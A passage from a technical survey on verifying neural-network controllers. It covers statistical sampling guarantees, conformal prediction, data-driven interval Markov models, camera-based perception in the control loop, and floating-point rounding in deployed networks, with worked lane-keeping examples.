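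Part of the continuous-time theorem by Neustroev and colleagues has a similar problem. Besides the reach-avoid bound, the theorem includes the claim that the loop will stay in the target forever with a stated probability. The conditions require V to fall on average in the outer part of the target but not in an innermost region, yet the proof applies the maximal inequality as if V were a supermartingale there too. The loop can return to the innermost region and leave it again any number of times, and each time it has another chance to leave the target.

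Their pendulum is a counterexample. Its angular velocity receives random pushes of constant strength, while the controller's torque is bounded inside the target. The velocity therefore eventually leaves any bounded range, so the probability of staying in the target forever is 0. Kong and colleagues use the reach-avoid bound, which does not depend on this step.

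## Guarantees drawn from samples

The methods described so far need a mathematical description of the loop. A statistical method can instead run the loop many times, in simulation or in reality, and infer the failure probability from the results. The size of the network then affects only how long each run takes.

A guarantee drawn from samples includes a confidence level as well as a probability of staying safe, for example "with 95 per cent confidence, the loop stays safe in at least 99 per cent of runs". A supermartingale certificate also permits some failures, but its bound on their probability is certain as long as its assumptions hold.

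### How many runs are enough

Suppose the loop's true success probability is below c. The probability that K independent runs all succeed is then less than cᴷ. If K is so large that cᴷ is at most α, a loop that falls short of c passes the test with probability at most α. Solving for K gives

K ≥ log(1/α) / log(1/c).

For c = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the test needs 299 runs without a failure.

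| Required success probability | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 1375 |
| 0.999 | 2995 | 13,809 |
| 0.999999 | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |

The required number of runs grows much more slowly with confidence than with reliability. Cutting α from one in twenty to one in a million multiplies the number of runs by less than five, but each additional nine in the success probability multiplies it by ten. If each run of a vehicle lasts ten seconds, three million runs take 347 days of continuous driving.

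The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to give the same guarantee as 299 runs with no failures. An engineer who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 473 gives the loop two chances to pass. This raises α, the chance of passing a loop that falls just short of 99 per cent, from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. Testing many controllers also makes a false pass more likely. If 20 versions all fall slightly short of 99 per cent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

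The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the formula to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed is α. For the lane-keeping loop with Gaussian noise, 1000 runs of 100 steps produce about 103 failures. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure probability is then at most 0.120, close to the true value of 0.103. With 10,000 runs, the limit is about 0.108. The ten-cell model and the best simple certificate gave about 0.11 and 0.12, but they required the plant equation and the noise distribution.

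### A statistical test for missed deadlines

Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, apply this reasoning to late control commands. An automaton of hits and misses, as in the section on timing, describes which deadlines the controller may miss. The question is again how far missed deadlines can push the plant off its normal path. With 150 steps there are far too many permitted patterns to check one by one, so the method samples them:

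1. Simulate 50 random patterns. The largest deviation plus 0.001 is the first candidate for the bound.
2. Simulate K new patterns. If none of them exceeds the candidate, return it.
3. Otherwise, take a pattern that exceeds it as a counterexample. The new candidate is this pattern's deviation plus 0.001. Go back to step 2.

The main experiments use c = 0.99 and α = 0.00000239, which gives K = 1288 and a bound that holds for at least 99 per cent of patterns. K does not depend on the number of steps or on how the scheduler handles late jobs.

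The test is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for the unknown probability that a pattern stays within the bound. Ghosh and colleagues treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After K patterns within the bound, the probability that the true value is below c is cᴷ⁺¹. This would allow one fewer run than the formula above, but they use the formula's K. The choice of prior has a larger effect. A pessimistic prior that peaks at 0.25 requires about twice as many samples. A prior that peaks at 0.99 also requires more than the uniform one, because it puts a lot of weight just below 0.99, and ruling those values out takes many samples.

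The value of α applies to one test, and each refinement adds another test. Because each round draws new patterns, the total error probability is at most the sum over all rounds, which would stay below 0.00024 even after 100 rounds.

The controller may miss up to three deadlines in a row, or one for the unstable plant. The next table compares the sampled bounds with results from the reachable-set method, which Xu and colleagues also used to follow all permitted patterns of missed deadlines a few steps at a time. The sampled bounds are averages over 50 repetitions of the whole procedure.

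| Plant | Policy after a miss | Sampled bound | Reachable-set bound | Sampling, seconds | Reachable sets, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuit | All four | 2.277 | 2.277 | 1.7–1.9 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Electric steering | Hold, kill job | 4.568 | 4.795 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Electric steering | Zero, kill job | 9.297 | 10.226 | 2.9 | 47 |
| Electric steering | Hold, skip next | 4.573 | 8.882 | 1.8 | 178 |
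| Electric steering | Zero, skip next | 9.168 | 10.625 | 2.9 | 183 |
| Unstable plant | Hold, kill job | 3.959 | 4.269 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Unstable plant | Zero, kill job | 14.969 | none | 2.5 | over an hour |
| Unstable plant | Hold, skip next | 4.632 | 5.162 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Unstable plant | Zero, skip next | 12.767 | none | 3.0 | over an hour |
| Model racing car | Hold, kill job | 10.42 | 10.425 | 1.8 | 171 |
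| Model racing car | Other three | 18.5–19.1 | none | 2.8–3.1 | over an hour |

Sampling never took more than about three seconds, even where the reachable-set method ran out of time. Its bounds are smaller but guarantee less, because a sampled bound may leave out one in a hundred permitted patterns, while a reachable-set bound covers them all. For electric steering with a held command and skipped jobs, the deviation under the worst pattern could be anything up to 8.882.

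Repeating the procedure can also give a noticeably different sampled bound. For the unstable plant with a zero command and killed jobs, the standard deviation across repetitions was 1.17. A higher c generally raises the average bound and narrows the spread, although the racing car's bound still varied widely at c = 0.9999, where each test needs about 130,000 patterns.

### Linear plants and uniformly drawn misses

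All four plants and their controllers are linear. The statistics don't depend on this, since the formula for K uses only the number of successes. But linearity lets each simulation cover a whole set of starting states, because a linear plant turns a polygon of states into another polygon and the computer only has to move the corners. This shortcut doesn't work with a neural controller. The tester can instead draw the starting state at random too, but the guarantee then weights starting states by how often the test draws them.

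Ghosh and colleagues suggest approximating a nonlinear plant by a linear one whose trajectories stay within δ of the true ones, and adding δ to the bound. The correction should be 2δ, because the trajectory with misses and the trajectory without them can each be off by δ.

The second assumption is more questionable. The test draws uniformly from all permitted patterns, which implies a rather odd distribution of misses. If the controller may miss up to three deadlines in a row, a uniformly drawn pattern misses about 43 per cent of all deadlines. That is probably far more than most working controllers miss, so the assumption looks pessimistic.

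A guarantee drawn from samples can also be much too optimistic. In one lane-keeping example, the vehicle starts at an offset of 0.1, there is no noise, and the first step is on time. The controller holds its last command when it misses a deadline, and it may miss two in a row. Fewer than one in 500 uniformly drawn patterns take the vehicle out of its lane within 150 steps. A test with 299 runs therefore passes about 60 per cent of the time, and its claim that at least 99 per cent of patterns are safe is true. But if another task occupies the processor for two periods out of every three, the controller misses two deadlines after each one it meets. The offset then almost doubles with each burst of misses, and the vehicle is always out of its lane after 12 steps.

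This can be fixed by drawing patterns from a distribution fitted to measured timing, including burst lengths, because the method works with any distribution that a computer can sample. The bound also depends on which patterns are permitted. When the sampled patterns could contain one more consecutive miss, some exceeded the old bound on each of the four plants.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses scores from past runs to bound the score of the next run, without assuming any particular distribution. Worse runs receive higher scores. In the lane-keeping loop, the score can be the vehicle's greatest distance from the centre during the run. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method's use in control.

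Given the scores of K calibration runs and a permitted failure probability δ, let p be (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The bound is the p-th smallest score. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest score. If p is larger than K, there are too few runs for a finite bound.

The argument requires the K + 1 runs, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1, so it is among the p smallest with probability at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ.

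For the Gaussian lane-keeping loop over 100 steps, a large calibration set gives a bound of about 1.06 for δ = 0.05, which is outside the lane. For δ = 0.15, the bound is about 0.965, so the next run stays in the lane with probability at least 0.85.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee with only one probability, which averages over the calibration runs as well as the new run. A success probability of 0.99 requires 99 calibration runs, a third of the number in the earlier formula. But there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99⁹⁹) that fewer than 99 per cent of future runs will respect the resulting bound. An engineer who will rely on one calibration set for years should ask for a separate confidence, which again requires 299 runs.

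The score can also be the error of a prediction. A monitor in a moving vehicle might predict the vehicle's path over the next few seconds and widen that path by the conformal bound. If the widened path avoids the unsafe states, the vehicle will probably stay safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Lindemann and colleagues call this online verification, as opposed to offline verification of the whole system before it runs.

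In a control loop, the exchangeable unit is normally a whole run. Successive positions of one vehicle depend on each other, so a drive of 10,000 steps does not supply 10,000 calibration scores.

Exchangeability also fails when conditions change after calibration. If an engineer calibrates the lane-keeping loop on a level road and the vehicle then drives on a slope that adds 0.1 to every disturbance, the bound of 0.965 holds in about 72 per cent of runs instead of 85. The engineer cannot detect this drop from the calibration data. The distribution of runs also changes if the network is retrained or the controller starts using the conformal bound to choose its commands. In each case the old scores come from a different loop, so the engineer needs new runs or a proven limit on the change.

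### How badly a run fails

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) give each run a robustness value, the smallest margin by which it met the safety requirement. A car whose closest distance to a wall was one metre has a robustness of one metre, and a negative value means a violation. Unlike a count of failures, robustness distinguishes a vehicle that touches the edge of its lane from one that ends up in a ditch.

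A risk metric summarises these values. Value-at-risk at the 95 per cent level is the loss that only 5 per cent of runs exceed, and conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in those runs. In the lane-keeping loop, the median run keeps a margin of about 0.17 over 100 steps, but the worst 5 per cent of runs leave the lane by at least 0.06, and by 0.14 on average.

Cleaveland and colleagues use independent runs to estimate an upper bound on the risk, with a stated confidence. As with conformal prediction, this bound may not hold if the real system differs from the model that produced the data. However, if real trajectories stay close to the model's, the real risk exceeds the estimated risk by only a limited amount, which they call the risk verification gap. Their two cases are a miniature racing car that steers by laser measurements and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both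 with networks that learned on a simplified model.

The lane-keeping loop shows why stability helps. Suppose each real disturbance differs from the modelled one by at most 0.1. The controller removes four fifths of any difference at every step, so the real and modelled vehicles stay within 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125 of each other while both are in the lane. If the modelled vehicle stays within 0.875 of the centre, the real one is therefore safe. The modelled vehicle does so for 100 steps with probability 0.65, so the real one is safe over those steps with at least that probability.

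For systems without such stability, Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the gap from trajectories of both systems. Their estimate requires data from the real system and again holds only for the conditions in which they collected that data.

### Finite models with estimated probabilities

Sampling whole runs gives little information about rare starting states or about a controller that doesn't exist yet. The alternative is to sample single steps and use them to estimate intervals for the transition probabilities of a finite model. The recursion for interval Markov decision processes (IMDPs) still applies, but the intervals contain the true probabilities only with a stated confidence.

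In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) assume that the next state is a function of the current state and input, plus noise from an unknown distribution. For each cell and action, the next state before noise lies in a known set. They add each of N noise samples to this set and count how often the whole shifted set lands inside a target cell and how often any part of it touches that cell. Clopper–Pearson limits on these two counts give the lower and upper transition probabilities.

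In the one-cell model of the lane, the vehicle's distance from the centre before noise is between 0 and 0.2. A noise sample counts towards the upper limit if it would push the vehicle out of the lane from any of these positions, which happens with probability 0.00426. About 43 of 10,000 samples do so, giving an upper limit of 0.00554 per step at 95 per cent confidence. The guaranteed probability of surviving 100 steps is then 0.57, compared with 0.68 when the noise distribution is known.

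The dynamics can also be unknown, as long as the engineer can sample them without noise and knows a Lipschitz constant, which lets each sample provide information about nearby states. The noise must be independent from step to step and must not depend on the state. Nazeri and colleagues design a controller instead of checking a fixed network, but the same counts work for a neural loop if a network verifier supplies the set of positions before noise is added.

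### Sharing the confidence among many estimates

A guarantee from a finite model is sound only if all its intervals are correct at once. The usual approach is to use a union bound, which limits the probability that at least one interval is wrong to the sum of the individual error probabilities. This holds even if the intervals depend on each other, so all of them can be computed from the same noise samples.

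A ten-cell model of the lane has ten starting cells and eleven possible targets, counting the unsafe state. With two limits for each pair, there are 220 limits. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each limit may be wrong with probability 0.05/220, or 0.00023. At this level, the upper limit for 43 events in 10,000 samples rises from 0.0055 to 0.0071.

The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, for an error of at most e in a single limit that may fail with probability β, it is enough to have

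N ≥ log(1/β) / (2e²),

where log is the natural logarithm. For e = 0.01 and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, this gives about 15,000 samples for one limit, 42,000 for 220 limits and 119,000 for a billion.

The final result of Nazeri and colleagues multiplies the error probability by the largest possible number of transitions. It therefore avoids the error that Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) object to in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, which is reusing the same confidence in several stages of inference without dividing it. Longer runs do not require a further division, because each interval describes a fixed probability and, if it is correct at one step, it is correct at all of them.

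### Fewer estimates, and more data than a vehicle can collect

The factored method reduces the number of estimates by treating each state variable separately. If the noise in different variables is independent, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of one probability per variable. With four variables and 30 intervals for each, a factored model stores 6750 times fewer probability limits than an ordinary IMDP. The method works directly with observed transitions, so it doesn't require measuring the noise or sampling the noise-free dynamics. It uses known Lipschitz constants to extend each observed transition to a box that covers every starting state in the cell.

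The table gives the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal, with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. Each sample is one observed transition.

| System | State variables | Samples per cell and input | Ordinary IMDP | Factored IMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1000 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 25,000 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1000 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 25,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
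| Planar robot | 4 | 1000 | out of memory | 0.50 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 25,000 | out of memory | 0.87 |

The planar robot's model has 810,000 cells and nine inputs, so taking 25,000 samples for each pair of cell and input requires about 180 billion transitions. A real robot that records ten transitions a second would need almost 580 years to collect them. At this scale, the method is practical only with a fast simulator, and the guarantee then applies to the simulator.

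Assuming independent noise is also restrictive. A gust that changes a car's position and heading together violates this assumption, unless a change of coordinates separates the two effects.

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, make fewer assumptions. They estimate the distribution of the next state by placing a small smooth bump around each observed transition and adding the bumps up. They also estimate the Lipschitz constant from data instead of assuming it is known, and they don't require the noise to be additive or bounded. But their guarantee is asymptotic. The error shrinks to zero as the data set grows, but the guarantee gives no definite confidence for a given data set.

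The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)) for n samples and d state variables. Halving it takes 16 times as much data with one state variable and 128 times as much with four. With a Hoeffding bound, halving the error in the estimate of a single probability takes four times as much data.

### Certificates from samples cover one step

Wu and colleagues use samples to derive a safety guarantee for a single step when the engineer does not know the plant, the noise distribution, or any Lipschitz constant. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe set, measured by volume, contains only states from which the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

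One method draws random states, observes one transition from each and searches for a barrier function, which is positive or zero in the safe set and negative outside. A linear program adjusts the function's coefficients until every sampled transition meets the barrier condition. If it succeeds and there are enough samples, the probability of an unsafe next state, averaged over states and disturbances, is at most α₁α₂. The fraction of states with a risk above α₂ is then at most α₁, since a larger fraction would push the average above α₁α₂.

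For α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the method needs 15,053 samples with two state variables and 114,253 with seven. The sample size depends on the number of coefficients, which doubles with each added variable in these experiments, although Wu and colleagues describe the sample size as independent of the number of variables.

The barrier function is unnecessary for this result. The linear program can set all coefficients to zero, and the barrier condition then holds whenever the next state is safe. The program therefore succeeds exactly when every sampled next state is safe. Checking those states directly gives the same guarantee. By the formula at the start of this section, this check needs only 5520 samples, regardless of the number of variables.

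Another of their methods makes better use of the certificate by finding a function that bounds the average risk, based on many disturbances observed from each sampled state. The guaranteed probability can therefore vary from state to state. In a model of two interacting species, some disturbances lead out of the safe set and the first method fails, but this one still gives useful bounds from about 17 million transitions.

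Wu and colleagues propose reapplying the one-step guarantee at every step while the system runs, but this does not guarantee safety over a long run. If each step is safe with probability 0.95, the chance of surviving 100 independent steps is 0.006. The excluded states are also a problem because the loop may visit them often. In the lane-keeping loop, the vehicle spends about 13 per cent of its time in the 5 per cent of the lane nearest the centre.

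## Neural perception in the loop

A network that reads camera images is harder to verify than one that reads the state, because the state determines only part of each image. An aircraft can be at the same spot on a runway at noon, at dusk or in rain, and the camera delivers a different image each time. If q(k) stands for everything in the scene that affects the image but isn't part of the plant's state, the command is

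u(k) = N(image(x(k), q(k))).

The methods that bound a network's output start from a set of inputs. For a controller that reads the state, this set is a box, such as all offsets between 0.2 and 0.3. For a controller that reads camera images, it is the set of all images the camera could deliver from those states, which has no formal description. An engineer would have to define every combination of pixels that looks like a runway, as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) note in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Verifiers can check that slight noise in the pixels hardly changes the output, but that check doesn't cover larger changes to the image, such as a skid mark or different light.

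Images also have too many inputs for a grid. Even an image of 8 × 16 grey pixels has 128 inputs, and dividing each into two intervals gives more than 10³⁸ cells.

### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues studied a taxiing aircraft like the one in the section on timing. Its steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p and θ are a network's estimates of the distance from the centre line and the heading error. They replaced the camera with a second network that generates images:

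1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known position and heading, and reduced them to 8 × 16 grey pixels.
2. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). It consists of a generator, which produces an image for a given state, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator also receives two random numbers between −1 and 1, called latent variables. These account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
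3. They trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, to imitate the generator, because most verifiers need a plain ReLU network.
4. They fed this network's output into the controller.

The result is a single network with four inputs, two for the state and two for the latent variables. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell, over all its states and all permitted latent values. The rest of the analysis is the same as for a controller that reads the state. They proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a fairly small heading error stays on the runway. If the heading error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft is also near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe such generators as the state of the art for verifying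 controllers that read images.

The proof covers the images that the simplified generator can produce, which differ from the camera's images in several ways. The training images show one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also restricted the latent variables to values between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits of the original range. This removed 36 per cent of the possible latent pairs.

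Even within these conditions, the generator rarely reproduces a real image exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. This helps compare generators, but a small distance in pixels does not guarantee a similar command. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that a stand-in for the camera has to match it only in what the controller responds to. If every real image led to a command within e of one that some generated image leads to in the same state, widening the range of commands by e would make the proof valid for the real camera. But engineers can test this condition only on images they have collected.

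The newest version of this approach, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), bounds the images the generator can produce from any permitted latent values, then bounds the resulting commands and next states. It also searches for counterexamples and analyses the loop both forwards and backwards. These improvements make the analysis less conservative, but the proof still depends on how well the generator matches the camera.

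### Measured error rates in place of the network

The second approach removes the camera and the network from the model and replaces them with measured error rates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) applies it to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system for guiding aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, far larger than those the generator above produces.

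They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted how often it confused one class with another. These counts form a confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each reading, as in this table for the heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
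| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A similar table covers five classes of position. At each step of the resulting Markov chain, the model draws a reading from these tables, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next class. The network's size does not affect the model's size. The model checker PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds to check 30 steps.

Based on the published probabilities, an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has about a 17 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within ten control steps. A run-time guard reduces this to about 9 per cent. The guard checks values inside the network for patterns that accompanied errors in earlier tests. It rejects about 18 per cent of images, and the system then takes another image, up to ten times.

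Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, use such checks to design a controller. Their method, DeepDECS, builds separate confusion matrices for inputs that pass the checks and for those that fail. In one test, a network predicts whether a mobile robot is on a collision course. When the robot is not on a collision course, the network is right 95 per cent of the time if its prediction passes a confidence check, but only 50 per cent if it fails. The controller can therefore rely more on predictions that pass. Controllers designed as if the network were always right performed quite differently from what their model predicted.

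Measured rates are only estimates. TaxiNet never classified "left" as "right" in 2101 images, but this shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of this error is below about 0.0014. Rates also vary within a class, for example because an obstacle is easier to detect at 20 metres than at 25. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) account for both problems by computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for each range of distances and widening it by an estimate of how much the detection rate changes within that range. The resulting interval Markov decision process is sound with a stated confidence, provided that the estimated change is large enough, which they assume rather than prove.

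One test used a simulated car that brakes when the object detector YOLO11 recognises a stationary car ahead. Starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The proposed model's bounds always contained the true probability of safety, whereas the bounds from a model with single estimated rates never did.

The 181,000 images behind the test's intervals came from only 500 approaches to the obstacle, or about 360 per approach. Clopper–Pearson intervals require independent samples, but successive images of the same car in the same light are not independent, so the intervals may be too narrow.

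### A bound on the estimation error

The third approach is to assume a known bound on the error in the network's state estimate and verify the loop against every error within that bound, without modeling images.

Suppose a camera network in the lane-keeping loop estimates the offset as x + e, and the controller uses this estimate in place of x. Within the lane, the loop becomes

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − (x(k) + e(k)) + w(k) = 0.2x(k) − e(k) + w(k).

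The estimation error acts just like another disturbance. If |e| ≤ b and |w| ≤ 0.1, the smallest interval that the vehicle never leaves has radius 1.25(b + 0.1). This fits into the lane as long as b is at most 0.7. (If the estimate lies outside the lane, the controller's limit of ±1 only reduces the effect of the error.)

For plants with several variables, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute the worst case on a grid. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative sign inside the unsafe set. In discrete time, the smallest margin that an adversary can force from step k onwards is

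m(k, x) = the smaller of l(x) and the minimum of m(k+1, x′),

where x′ ranges over the next states for all permitted errors and disturbances. If m(0, x) is positive, no sequence of errors makes the loop unsafe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version, in which m solves a differential equation. At every moment, the adversary picks the error that reduces the margin fastest.

For a simple controller, Lin and colleagues find this worst error exactly. For a neural controller, they use α,β-CROWN to bound its commands over all estimates within the error bound, then let the adversary pick any command in that range. This is conservative because some of those commands may not result from any possible error. A strict proof would also have to bound the numerical error of the grid solver.

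In one comparison, a rover had to avoid an obstacle while its position estimate could be wrong by up to half a metre in each direction. The set of states that the set-based tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. For a different controller, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from each state with randomly drawn errors. These runs missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found, probably because random errors partly cancel, while an adversary can choose errors that keep pushing in the same direction.

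Finding a bound that holds is difficult. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculate a bound on how far a network's output can move if its input image changes by a limited amount. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, with outputs spanning about 1.3, the bound averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.29. The bound covers only the effect of changing the image. They assume that the network is exactly right on the original image, and say that bounding the network's own inaccuracy is generally very challenging.

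Lin and colleagues instead take the bound from errors on test images. For the taxiing aircraft, they prove safety over 20 seconds with a bound that covers 99.68 per cent of these errors. With a bound that covers 99.7 per cent, the controller is unsafe at the same settings but safe at others. At ten images a second, a 20-second run contains 200 images. If the errors were independent, at least one would exceed the bound used in the proof in about 47 per cent of runs. The proof would not apply to those runs, though the aircraft might still stay on the runway.

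### Wrong frames in a row

Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, because the scene that caused the first error is usually still there in the next frame. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark scenes. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointed straight ahead, the network classified both its position and heading correctly 964 times in bright scenes and misclassified the heading as pointing to one particular side 44 times. In dark scenes, it was correct 499 times and made this mistake 621 times.

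Suppose the lane-keeping network fails in 5 per cent of frames, each time reporting an offset of 0, so the controller does nothing. With |w| ≤ 0.1, a vehicle that has settled near the centre is at most 0.25 from it after one wrong frame, 0.40 after two consecutive wrong frames, 0.58 after three and 0.80 after four. After five, it can be 1.06 from the centre, which is outside the lane.

If errors are independent, the chance that five given consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The next table keeps the overall error rate at 5 per cent but varies the chance that a wrong frame is followed by another.

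| Chance that the frame after a wrong one is also wrong | Five given frames all wrong | Five wrong in a row within 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 0.0000003 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.30 |

If a network misreads 5 per cent of frames, and a wrong frame has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, then assuming independence understates the probability that five given consecutive frames are all wrong by a factor of about 100,000. If an engineer knows only the 5 per cent error rate, the lowest sound upper bound on that probability is 0.05, because wrong frames could come in very long stretches.

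In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, describes how repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and a dangerous left turn. Rain or snow can cause such a series of errors, so the relationship between single-frame and sequence error rates depends on the weather.

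**Confusion matrices** are unsound when errors persist from one image to the next, unless the model accounts for that persistence. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume independently drawn images. If each new image fails their guard's check with probability 0.179, ten in a row fail about once in 30 million attempts. But if low sun causes the first failure, the next nine images will probably fail too, and the probability of ten failures in a row could be as high as 0.179. DeepDECS also draws a new, independent prediction each time the robot waits and tries again.

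Probability intervals do not solve this by themselves. In the last row of the table, a frame is wrong with probability 0.9 after a wrong frame and 0.005 after a correct one. An interval from 0.04 to 0.06 contains neither value. An interval from 0.005 to 0.9 would be sound, but the adversary could then choose 0.9 at every step, which makes the bound nearly useless. As with bursts of missed deadlines, it is better to add a variable to the model's state, here one that records whether the last frame was wrong. In practice, the state may have to include light, weather and road surface, with error rates measured separately for each.

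Analysis with an **image generator** remains sound when errors persist if it considers all latent values at every step, as Katz and colleagues do. The adversary can then keep the same misleading scene indefinitely. It can also change the scene between frames, which makes the result more conservative. Soundness also requires that, for every image the camera delivers, the generator can produce one that leads to the same command in the same state. A generator trained only on clear-weather images doesn't meet this condition in rain. A model that instead draws new latent values at random for each frame wrongly treats errors as independent across frames, as some confusion-matrix models do.

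**Error bounds** also remain sound as long as every error in operation stays within the bound, because the adversary can repeat the worst error at every step. When the lane-keeping network reports 0, its error equals the vehicle's offset, which can be as large as 1 within the lane. The loop tolerates only 0.7, so the analysis correctly yields no proof of safety. But if an engineer chooses a bound that covers 95 per cent of the test errors, it may leave out the frames in which the network fails. The proof then succeeds but does not cover a vehicle that meets five such frames in a row.

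An engineer can obtain a probability of safety without assuming that errors in different frames are independent by applying conformal prediction to whole drives and scoring each drive by its largest estimation error. If the loop is safe for all errors within the resulting bound, the next drive is safe with at least the probability that the bound holds. This method requires conditions to stay the same after calibration, which is hard to meet with vision networks. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) points out that a new environment can violate the assumptions about the network on which a proof relies.

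## From the verified model to the running system

Even with perfect sensors, the running system differs from the verified model. Its processor rounds numbers, its software may convert units wrongly, and its tyres wear down after testing ends.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network computes in floating point, which rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of significant digits. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1001. The hardware and its software libraries determine the order of additions in long sums, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

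Rounding can break properties that hold exactly for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which often replaces S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation. Over the real numbers, SoftSign always rises with x, but in 32-bit floating point it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

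Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in 2025 that such differences can invalidate a verifier's answer. A verifier that correctly bounds the real-valued network is sound in theory but can still be wrong about the deployed network. The problem affected every verifier they tested.

For ordinary networks, the danger from rounding seems small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined three image classifiers that a formally verified tool had certified as robust, meaning that no small change to the image alters the predicted class. Rounding produced false certificates only for changes of about a millionth or less, and a search found none at the sizes of change that matter in practice. After an adversary altered the same networks, with almost no loss of accuracy, the search refuted between 0.25 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates. A tool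 that models only real-number arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. To account for this, a tool can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but many don't. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, CORA, nnenum and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. Tsao and Talbot report in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the GPU version of the verifier PyRAT lacks the numerical soundness of its CPU version.

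### Proofs that include the rounding

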